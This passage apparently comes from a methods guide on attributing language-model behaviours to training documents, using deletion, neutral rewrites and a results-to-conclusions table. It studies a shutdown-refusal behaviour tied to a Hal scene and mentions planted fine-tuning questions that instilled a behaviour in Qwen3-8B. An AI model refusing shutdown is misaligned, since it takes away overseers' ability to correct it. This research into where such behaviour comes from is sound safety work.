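The failure of deletion in this study could also have several explanations. The fine-tuning data may have contained many other examples that taught abstention, which would make doubling ineffective as well. On the invented curve, doubling all 40 documents raises the answer's log-probability by only 0.024 nats. Redundancy would not explain the effects in the wrong direction, but noise might, since Luo and colleagues show the spread between random sets but not between repeated runs on the selected ones. Finally, the scores estimate changes in the log-probability of particular replies, and a small change there could leave the rate of abstention unchanged.

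Deletion worked much better in the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, where the planted questions were the only source of the behaviour and the ranking found most of them.

A neutral rewrite would better test the original text's effect. For fine-tuning data, the response would be replaced with an ordinary answer of similar length that neither shows the behaviour nor opposes it. For the shutdown refusal, the Hal scene could be edited so that the computer discusses the ship's course instead of asking the crew to stay. If this lowers the probability of the refusal more than a similar edit to a random scene, the original passage contributed to the refusal. Rewriting the scene so that Hal welcomes being switched off would probably have a larger effect, but it could come entirely from the new lines.

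### From the result to a conclusion

The table assumes that each comparison includes matched controls and, except in the first row, enough runs to detect the predicted effect.

| Observed result | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The interval includes both zero and the predicted effect. | The test was too weak. The ranking is neither confirmed nor refuted. |
| Removing the top documents does nothing, removing similar documents as well does nothing, and putting the top ones back does nothing. | The documents made no detectable contribution in this training procedure. Their high scores were probably noise. |
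| Removing the top documents does little, but removing similar documents as well has a large effect. | The model learned from documents of this kind, and the top ones may be replaceable members of the group. |
| After removal of the whole group, putting the top documents back restores more than putting back others from the group. | The ranking found the more effective members of a redundant group. |
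| Removing the whole group does nothing, but removing its parts has opposite effects, or removing either part has an effect that disappears when both go. | The group contains real causes whose effects cancel. |
| Removal from a late branch does nothing, but removal from the start of training has an effect. | The documents mattered before the branch began. |
| Deletion does nothing, but a small change in weight near the finished model has the predicted effect. | The score is right about small changes to this model. It does not support a claim about retraining. |
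| Deletion does nothing, but rewriting the top documents changes the behaviour more than rewriting random ones. | The documents are good places to intervene. Their original text may or may not have caused the behaviour. |
| Rewriting the top documents and rewriting random ones have the same large effect. | The new text changed the behaviour, and the ranking added nothing. |
| A neutral rewrite of the top documents weakens the behaviour more than a neutral rewrite of random ones. | The original text of the group contributed to the behaviour. |
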